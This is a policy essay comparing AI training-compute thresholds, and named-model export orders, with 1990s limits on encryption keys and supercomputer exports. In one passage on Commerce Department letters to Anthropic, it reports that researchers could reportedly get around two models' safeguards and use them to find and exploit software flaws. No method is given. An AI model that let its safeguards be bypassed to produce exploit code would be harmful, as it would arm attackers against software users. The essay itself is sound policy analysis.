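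The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that the best model came from the largest training run, which was not true in August 2025. The highest-scoring model then was GPT-5, which probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An open model that matched GPT-5 a year later should also need fewer than 10^26, provided that published methods had by then become about as good as those OpenAI used.

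The open models' own training runs are better evidence. If a developer publishes its methods, as DeepSeek has often done in its technical reports, N is at most the computation it used. Many leading open models use only some of their weights for each token, which keeps that computation low. The table applies the usual formula, six operations per active weight per token, to models of several sizes. The combinations are illustrations, not estimates for particular models.

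| Weights used per token | Training tokens | Pre-training operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 |
| 100 billion | 50 trillion | 3 × 10^25 |
| 100 billion | 167 trillion | 10^26 |

To reach 10^26 operations, a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would need more than ten times as many training tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but even a developer that had used 3 × 10^25 operations for pre-training would need more than twice that amount in later training.

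In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model released since then could have exceeded that number if it was dense or went through a very long course of reinforcement learning, but a sparse model of ordinary size is unlikely to have done so.

The threshold would therefore probably still have been 10^26 in 2026, even if open models had become far more capable than the closed ones BIS had in mind when it wrote the rule. The most likely exception is an open model trained with secret methods so efficient that matching it with published methods would take more than 10^26 operations. A developer with a closed model at 1.5 × 10^26 could not have ruled out that such a model existed, and would have had to send BIS a classification request to find out whether it needed a licence.

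## Keeping a number current: revision, delegated powers and named-model orders

BIS hoped that the open-weight floor would raise its threshold without further rulemaking. More often, governments update a threshold by amending it, redefining it after companies have designed around it, or letting an agency change it. They can also name the product they want to control instead of setting a number.

| Method | Case | Who must act | Time needed |
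|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated amendment | US limits on exported computers | The President, with a report to Congress | Six months' notice, later 60 days |
| Redrawing after avoidance | US limits on AI chips | BIS | 13 months between the first rule and its replacement |
| Delegated power | EU AI Act | The European Commission | Usually three months after it adopts a change |
| Scheduled review | California SB 53 | A state department, then the legislature | A yearly report, then a new law |
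| Named-model order | Letters to Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary | None |

### Computer limits from 1992 to 2006

The United States controls exports of fast computers because they have military uses, such as designing nuclear weapons. For years it set the limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. According to GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls*, a computer's MTOPS score indicates its raw speed but not how well it runs a particular program. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992.

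| Date | Highest performance allowed without a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian customers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian customers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian customers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all customers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
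| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |

The figures from 1996 onwards are for countries such as China, India and Russia, and the dates from 1999 onwards are announcement dates. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993 and reports a nearly thousandfold increase. The limit doubled about once a year on average, but the civilian limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, rose five times in the next two and a half, and then stayed at 190,000 for four.

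The limit had to rise somewhat, because by 2004 a new desktop PC scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limit, an American company would have needed a licence to sell many ordinary PCs to a shop in Beijing.

Congress wanted a say in the increases. Russia's nuclear weapons centre at Sarov had reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence requirement, and a Sun computer had turned up at a Chinese military research institute. A law of November 1997, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. If any of five senior officials objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

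The President could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report and waiting. The waiting period was six months at first and 60 days from October 2000. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, all the military uses of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security.

The President could raise the licence limit without the waiting period, so the two numbers diverged. In August 2000 President Clinton raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. An exporter selling a 20,000-MTOPS computer that autumn needed no licence but still had to notify the department and wait ten days. By the time the notification level reached 28,000, the licence limit was 85,000. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001) scheduled the notification level's next change for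 20 March, so the level of 28,000 lasted less than two months.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the President's 1999 report did not fully cover what the law required, and GAO made much the same complaint about the reports of 2000, 2001 and 2006. The clearest example is the report of December 2001, which justified a limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that 32-processor Intel Itanium servers, which performed at about that level, would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the report and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making such a server. A computer-industry coalition had asked for the increase. Commerce officials told GAO that they had not formally studied foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally.

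The law required officials to weigh the military risk of each increase, but they mostly reported what the industry expected to sell. None of this proves that 190,000 was the wrong number. The requirement to report did at least give an outside auditor a factual claim to check.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found a more basic problem. The limit applied to one computer at a time, but a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force. GAO called the control system ineffective, and the experts it consulted considered MTOPS an outdated measure.

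The limit still had some use despite clusters. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters could not match the capabilities of a stand-alone machine. GAO objected in 2002 that the higher limit would let countries buy computers they had found difficult to build.

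Raising the threshold did not fix the problems with measuring computers in MTOPS. A 1995 Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had already called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 law, which also set its notification level in MTOPS, obliged him to keep them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law.

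The replacement came in February 2006, after a panel of experts agreed on a new formula and the Wassenaar countries adopted it. The formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts additions and multiplications of long numbers, in trillions per second, and gives more weight to supercomputers built to process many numbers with one instruction. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO reported that it could not determine why officials chose a threshold of 0.75 over other figures they considered, because they had not documented their steps. It also found that the change freed 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002.

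The Defense Department replied that it was impractical to analyse every military use, and that computer systems last only three to six years. The first point is reasonable, since the law required more than anyone could deliver. The second is weaker because, as GAO answered, a computer that is obsolete in the United States may still be useful to another country's military. The designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, had used a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS.

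Repeated amendment therefore kept the computer limit roughly in step with the market, but not with the military risk. It was also a far better way to update the number than the unit. Officials changed the number six times in the ten years between the Stanford study and the replacement of the unit, MTOPS.

### Chips designed around the limits

Companies have responded to limits by asking for higher ones, as computer makers did, or by redesigning their products to stay below them, as chip makers did. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The original rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. NVIDIA then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections.

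A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) redrew the limits, explaining that some chips not restricted by the 2022 rule could train AI models nearly as well as those that were. It dropped the test that the A800 and H800 had avoided and set limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

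| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips bound for China in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse it |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse it |
| 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 up to 4,800 | 3.2 up to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

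The density limit addresses the chip industry's version of clustering. Suppose a company has a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6. It could divide the design into three smaller chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, and a customer could buy three times as many. But each smaller chip would still have a density of 6, so BIS would normally refuse the licence. If the company divided the design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,200 and fall outside every category. The customer would then have to connect four chips to restore the original power, with some loss of speed between them. The new limits made this kind of avoidance harder but still possible.

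In this case BIS could act alone, without a report to Congress or a waiting period. The new limits took effect in November 2023, about thirteen months after the first ones were released in October 2022, and companies could legally sell the redesigned chips in the meantime. BIS gave exporters 30 days' notice of most of the changes. Some had asked for longer, but BIS argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. The six-month wait that Congress required for computers did not create this risk, because those changes loosened the controls and buyers gained nothing by purchasing early.

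The weakness of this method is that each new set of limits, like the 40-bit key limit, also tells designers what to aim for.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also keep the technical limits the same and change how it reviews export license applications for products above them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this in January, when it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China.

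### Powers to revise the AI thresholds

The European Commission can change the AI Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers granted in the original law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators without a new law, so it can consider more than training compute.

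In September 2026, *Beyond Training* listed the 10^25 threshold as still in force. By then the Act was two years old, and dozens of models had exceeded the threshold. The Commission may think the number is right, but a power to revise a threshold doesn't come with a deadline, and an agency that leaves the threshold alone doesn't have to explain why.

The Commission's second power is to designate individual models that fall below the threshold but should still be covered. It can consider a model's test results and its reach in the market, including whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated any model this way. Such models are hard to find because a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone. The Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to a model they consider dangerous.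 A developer who disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider each year whether the law's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, need updating, and to send its recommendations to the legislature. The department can't change the number itself. The legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it, and legislators can ignore the advice. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so the procedure could not have changed anything by late 2026. Still, SB 53 guarantees an annual written review of the threshold, which the European law doesn't.

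### Orders that name a product

Under American export rules, BIS can tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, even if the product is below every published limit. In April 2025 it used this power to require a licence to send NVIDIA's H20 chip to China, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. The only public record of the letter was NVIDIA's notice to investors, according to an article in the National Law Review. That July the government reversed the decision and sales resumed, again without a public document.

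The Commerce Department applied the same method to AI models on 12 June 2026. A letter from Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which it had released days earlier. A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Users could then have the models find unknown security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in an analysis published by Mondaq (2026) that the order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

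Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in July.

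The letter applied only to two named models and left thousands of harmless ones alone. Officials needed no proxy for capability, because they were responding to a specific report about what the two models could do. A training-compute threshold that covered them would also have covered others of similar size. The letter took effect at once, while a new rule might have arrived after the models had been in use for months.

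The order was much less precise about users. According to Mayer Brown, one of its two legal grounds was the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models, a provision tied to specific countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied equally to a Canadian office worker and a Chinese spy, and because of how Anthropic's service worked, it also shut out Americans.

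The letters also made licensing much less predictable. Unlike a developer facing a published compute threshold, Anthropic could not work out in advance that these models would need a licence, and other developers could not use the letters to judge their own models. None of the documents appeared in the Federal Register. Even companies that received no letter had reason to be cautious. OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval rights over some of its customers that month.

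The legal basis was also uncertain. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The January 2025 rule had controlled only the transfer of weights. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. A regulator who acts quickly by letter may therefore have to defend the decision in court after it has already harmed the affected companies.

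A named-model order can also go out of date, because it doesn't cover equally capable models that appear later. On 16 July Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which ranked above Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard. The ranking shows how soon a list of names can need additions, although it doesn't show that K3 was as good as Fable 5 at finding security flaws. A licence requirement for K3 would have achieved little anyway, because Moonshot had promised to publish the weights within two weeks.

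Mayer Brown suggests using letters as a first step. Once BIS knows which technical features make a model dangerous, it could publish them in an export-control category reserved for newly controlled technologies. Other developers could then check their models against the description. This would restore some predictability, but BIS would again have to choose measurable features and keep the description current.

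### A fixed number again

The November 2026 rule that removed the open-weight floor also brought back a fixed number, this time for remote use of AI chips. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 (National Law Review, 2026).

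An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. If the total is the sum of the chips' TPPs, 12 million is the capacity of about 750 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, they would perform almost 10^25 operations in a year, enough to bring a model close to the EU's threshold. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26.

The rule avoids one mistake of the computer limits by counting total capacity instead of the power of each machine. Holland & Knight says the rule treats separate data centres as one if they are connected and operate as a single resource, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by splitting the chips between two buildings. A Chinese company that rents 10 million units from each of three unconnected data centres might still stay below the limit at each one.

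Summaries of the rule also differ on what counts towards the total. Holland & Knight describes the total as the capacity a data centre provides to "companies" in the restricted countries, while the National Law Review describes it as the capacity provided to "a company". If ten Chinese customers each rent 2 million units from the same data centre, it exceeds the limit under the first reading but may not under the second.

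The number is harder to check than the earlier chip limits. An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP from its specifications, but only the data centre knows who rents the chips and how many each customer uses. BIS therefore expects exporters to obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers and their owners. According to Holland & Knight, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the restricted use if the data centre will not provide enough information. A data centre that starts renting more capacity to Chinese companies after the sale may need permission for chips it has already installed, and those already above the limit have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence.

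Better training methods will loosen the limit, but faster chips will not, because it is set in units of processing performance rather than numbers of chips. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold in a year, 12 million units will train a model that would take 36 million today. BIS would then have to cut the limit to 4 million units to hold the permitted capability steady.

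## Does the encryption record predict what happens to compute thresholds?

It is tempting to read the key limits of the 1990s as a forecast for AI law. The argument runs as follows.

1. Key length and training compute are both proxies, one for the protection a product gives and the other for the danger a model poses.
2. The cost of reaching either number falls exponentially.
3. Law changes more slowly than that.
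4. Training-compute thresholds will therefore fail as the key limits did.

The case against fixed numbers doesn't depend on encryption. Hooker argues that they suit quantities whose distribution hardly changes, such as babies' birth weights, and fail when the distribution moves quickly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that thresholds can quickly become too loose or too strict, and recommends reviewing them at least once a year. But encryption is a finished case with known dates and prices, so it can be used to check each premise of the argument.

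### What each number measures

Key length and training compute are both proxies, but key length is a much better one. For a given cipher, finding an n-bit key takes at most 2^n trials, and anyone can time a trial. Lenstra notes in *Key Lengths*, a chapter for a security handbook, that after extensive study nobody had found a better general attack on DES than trying every key.

Blaze and colleagues called it a "rash assumption" that a cipher has no shortcuts. But a shortcut can only reduce the attacker's work, so key length still gives a reliable maximum for that work.

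Training compute doesn't set an upper or lower limit on what a model can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly outscored Grok 3 with about a thirteenth of the estimated compute, a result that nobody could have predicted from the operation counts. Hooker reports that coding ability has risen fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have risen erratically. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that progress will still need large training runs but questions whether they will remain the main chokepoint.

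### The rates in one unit

Each added bit doubles the work of a key search, so a rate in doublings per year is also the number of bits that a key limit loses each year. The same unit works for training compute, where a threefold yearly gain is about 1.6 doublings (2^1.6 ≈ 3). The last column shows how long each rate takes to produce 16 doublings, the difference between a 40-bit and a 56-bit key.

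| What changes | Doublings per year | Years for 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, doubling every 18 months | 0.67 | 24 |
| Computation per dollar from AI chips, doubling every 2.1 years | 0.48 | 34 |
| Ease of factoring a 512-bit RSA key, 1994–1999 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, improving 3 times a year | 1.6 | 10 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, improving 6 times a year | 2.6 | 6 |
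| Largest training runs, growing 4 times a year | 2.0 | 8 |
| Largest training runs, growing 5 times a year | 2.3 | 7 |
| Speed of public DES searches, June 1997 to January 1999 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The 18-month rule closely matched the fall in the price of a key search. Lenstra measures an attack in dollar-days, the price of the machine multiplied by the days it needs. A 1980 design for a DES machine came to about 100 million dollar-days and Wiener's 1993 design to 150,000, a halving about every 17 months.

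Lenstra also turns the rule into a formula. He treats a DES key as adequate for business in 1982 and requires one more bit every 18 months after that. By this formula an 80-bit key was adequate until 2018, while a 40-bit key stopped being adequate in 1958, 34 years before the NSA agreed to it. (Advice ages as well as law. Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* describes the Deep Crack search of 1998 and then recommends keys of at least 64 bits, which by Lenstra's formula were adequate only until 1994.)

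The second premise therefore holds for both technologies, and more strongly for AI. AI's algorithmic efficiency alone improves two to four times as fast as the 18-month rule. The closest match from the 1990s is the 512-bit public-key limit, where better mathematics contributed about 1.1 doublings a year and faster computers contributed the rest. Lenstra points out that faster hardware makes all ciphers easier to attack, whereas a mathematical advance usually affects one kind and follows no schedule. The rapid gains in factoring did not continue after 1999, and AI's efficiency gains may not continue either.

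However, the AI rates in the table imply opposite changes to a threshold. Suppose that 10^26 operations was the right number in October 2023. To cover the same capabilities over the next three years, the threshold would have to halve 1.6 to 2.6 times a year. To keep its place relative to the largest training runs, it would have to double 2.0 to 2.3 times a year. By October 2026 the two resulting thresholds would be 11 to 15 doublings apart, a factor of roughly 1,700 to 27,000. That gap is almost as wide as the 16 doublings between 40-bit and 56-bit keys. A key limit meant to protect users only needed to rise, and people argued about how far. Transformer, which defends compute thresholds, calls the choice between raising and lowering them "a tricky debate" and leaves it open.

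### Why the public searches outran the trend

Doligez took eight days to find a 40-bit key in August 1995, and Deep Crack took 56 hours to find a 56-bit DES key less than three years later. At 0.67 bits a year, that 16-bit difference should have taken 24 years to overcome.

The comparison is most direct within a single cipher. Between June 1997 and January 1999, the speed of public DES searches rose about 160-fold, or 7.3 doublings in 19 months. Faster computers account for one doubling, and the rest came from recruiting more PCs and from Deep Crack's custom chips. Starting from Doligez's search, which attacked RC4, gives 18 doublings in under three and a half years. RC4 is slower to set up, but even after subtracting the full eight bits, or eight doublings, that Blaze and colleagues allowed for this, the rate is 2.9 doublings a year, more than four times the rate under the 18-month rule.

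The ability to search spread quickly, first to people with access to a laboratory's idle machines, then to thousands of volunteers, then to a civil-liberties group with a modest budget. The price of a search had not collapsed, however. Lenstra puts Deep Crack's price at $130,000, below EFF's own upper figure of $250,000. With an average search of four and a half days, that is nearly 600,000 dollar-days (price multiplied by search time), about four times Wiener's estimate of five years earlier.

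Neither route is likely to have the same effect on AI training. A key search can be split cleanly across many machines because none needs another's results. Chips training a model must constantly exchange updates to its weights, which is hard over home internet connections. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for building treaty checks into AI chips, training across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible.

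Splitting a run among a few data centres is more realistic. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that such methods undermine the thresholds, and notes that proposed identity checks on data-centre customers also use compute cutoffs. A developer could perhaps split a run to stay below the cutoff at each centre. Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. Splitting a run may hide it but doesn't make it cheaper, so it would not open frontier training to newcomers the way volunteer networks opened key search.

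Custom chips seem unlikely to speed up AI training as much as they sped up key search. Wiener's design tested keys 2,500 times as fast as a workstation because workstations weren't built for key search, whereas AI developers already train on chips designed for the purpose.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the publication of weights. When a developer releases a model's weights, everyone with suitable hardware gets its abilities in a day rather than over two or three years, without training anything. A training-compute threshold can be used to predict who will build a new ability first, but it is much less useful for predicting who will have that ability a year later.

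### Whether the law was slow

The third premise is wrong about the key limits, at least on average. The limit for mass-market software rose from 40 bits in July 1992 to 56 bits at the end of 1998, or 2.5 bits a year. That is nearly four times the rate the 18-month rule required, and the increase still exceeds the rule after subtracting eight bits to allow for RC4. The government needed to add only four or five bits over that period to keep protection at its 1992 level.

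At the end of 1998, finding a key of the permitted length cost about 3,000 times as much as in 1992, or at least a dozen times as much with the allowance for RC4. Less than three weeks later, Distributed.net and EFF nevertheless found a 56-bit key in under a day. The main problem was that the 40-bit limit gave too little protection from the beginning, and raising it in step with advances in computing would only have kept protection at that level.

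The premise fits AI law better. The 10^26 figure has not changed since October 2023, while the compute used in the largest runs, at fourfold growth a year, would have doubled six times. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it periodically. That increase is 3.3 doublings, and at the same growth rate the largest runs would grow by that much in about a year and a half.

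Early numbers also tend to spread. Hooker cites the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who thought the figures in the 2023 executive order had huge "signaling power". She suspects that the figures influenced the debate in Europe. American states kept using the figure after the order was revoked.

AI thresholds will probably face more pressure to rise than to fall. American software companies lost foreign sales because of the encryption key limit, so they lobbied to raise it from at least 1993. Trei also credits the public searches of 1995 with discrediting official assurances about 40-bit keys. The government raised the limit sixteen months later, not within a few months as Trei remembers. AI developers just above a compute threshold have a similar reason to ask for a higher one. Nobody loses sales because a threshold is too high, so no business has an obvious reason to campaign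 for a lower one as algorithms improve.

Some thresholds are meant to go out of date. Transformer suggests setting one just above the current generation of models, testing any model that crosses it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous. Its example was a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount people then expected GPT-5 to need. GPT-5 probably took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so it might have stayed under that threshold. Revising the threshold promptly would not have helped, because the mistake was predicting capability from compute.

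### What failure does to people

An outdated limit on key length causes harm directly. Netscape's foreign customers had weak protection because the company had built its product to comply with the limit. An outdated reporting threshold does less harm. A capable model below the threshold is as dangerous as it would have been without the law, and the developer of a harmless model above it has to write a report.

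A licensing threshold resembles the key limits more closely, since it can cut lawful foreign customers off from something they need. The government's orders to Anthropic in June 2026 illustrate this effect, although they named products instead of setting a number. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on countries that depend on foreign AI, reports that businesses that had built the affected models into their work had to stop mid-task. It adds that attackers can keep using published models of nearly the same ability, so a country may lose its best defensive tools while facing much the same threat.

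Encryption users also had an easy and lasting remedy, longer keys, once the government allowed them. Moving from 56 to 128 bits doubles the number of possible keys 72 times. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it would take 108 years to cancel that gain, provided nobody found a better attack. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) contrasts this advantage with computer security in general, where new attacks and defences appear quickly and the advantage can shift between attackers and defenders overnight. AI systems have already become very good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and he thinks it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

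Lifting the limits on encryption keys protected people, but repealing an outdated compute threshold would not protect anyone in the same way. The paper on hardware guarantees offers a partial substitute. It argues that even as algorithms become more efficient, developers with more compute will stay ahead of those with less, and can use their better models to build defences before a given ability takes little compute to achieve. On this view, rules should follow the frontier as it moves, and a fixed limit on capability matters less. This protection depends on the defences reaching the people who need them. *Sovereign by necessity* cites research on poorly funded organisations with old computer systems, which face stronger attackers but cannot readily adopt AI defences.

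### The argument about copying

Writers who compare AI controls with the encryption controls are usually discussing something broader than thresholds. *Sovereign by necessity* makes the standard argument that the encryption controls failed because people could copy and share software at almost no cost, and that published model weights raise the same problem. It adds that experts can move abroad and take their knowledge with them. ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability* also places AI in a series of strategic technologies that includes strong cryptography. Muffett is more definite in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*. He expects protecting weights to matter less over time because he watched earlier attempts to control the Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films.

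This argument is strong for published weights but weaker for closed models. Corgea's *The crypto wars are back this time over AI models* presents AI controls as a repeat of the encryption dispute, but concedes that a model customers reach over the internet, unlike published mathematics, has a point where access can be blocked. Restrictions on it are therefore easier to enforce. Corgea still objects that attackers don't apply for export licences, so the burden falls mostly on people working openly on defence.

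Cost also separates the two technologies. A programmer abroad could write a product using a strong cipher from a description of it, but a description is not enough to reproduce a frontier model. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the cost of the final training run for such models has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. The paper concludes that a determined government can always build last year's model but will still be behind. A control on the newest closed models can therefore delay their spread abroad in a way that a control on ciphers could not, provided that nobody steals or publishes the weights.

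Courts may also treat AI controls differently. Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption algorithm as a doctoral student at Berkeley and sued over the export rules that kept him from sharing it. His case reached a federal appeals court in the late 1990s and helped establish that the US Constitution sometimes protects source code as speech. An article in Lawfare argues against extending this protection to model weights, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other while weights only instruct a machine. If that is right, a future ban on publishing weights would avoid one of the legal challenges that the encryption controls faced. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, also treats the encryption controls as a precedent but says AI needs its own kind of controls, with particular attention to training data.

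### A break that anyone can check

People argued about what Doligez's search had cost, but he published the key he had found, so anyone could quickly confirm that it was correct by using it to decrypt the test order.

To show that a compute threshold has failed in the same way, a critic would have to prove that a model was trained with fewer operations than the threshold and that it can do what the threshold was meant to catch. The developer may keep the number of operations secret, and whether the model appears capable enough depends on the test. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that in July 2026 the open model Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, yet a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes found that it was still materially behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

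A convincing demonstration could also be dangerous to publish. Goldberg could publish every detail of his 40-bit search because the message he decrypted was only a recommendation to use a longer key. A researcher who got a small model to help design a biological weapon would have good reason to withhold the details others would need to check the claim.
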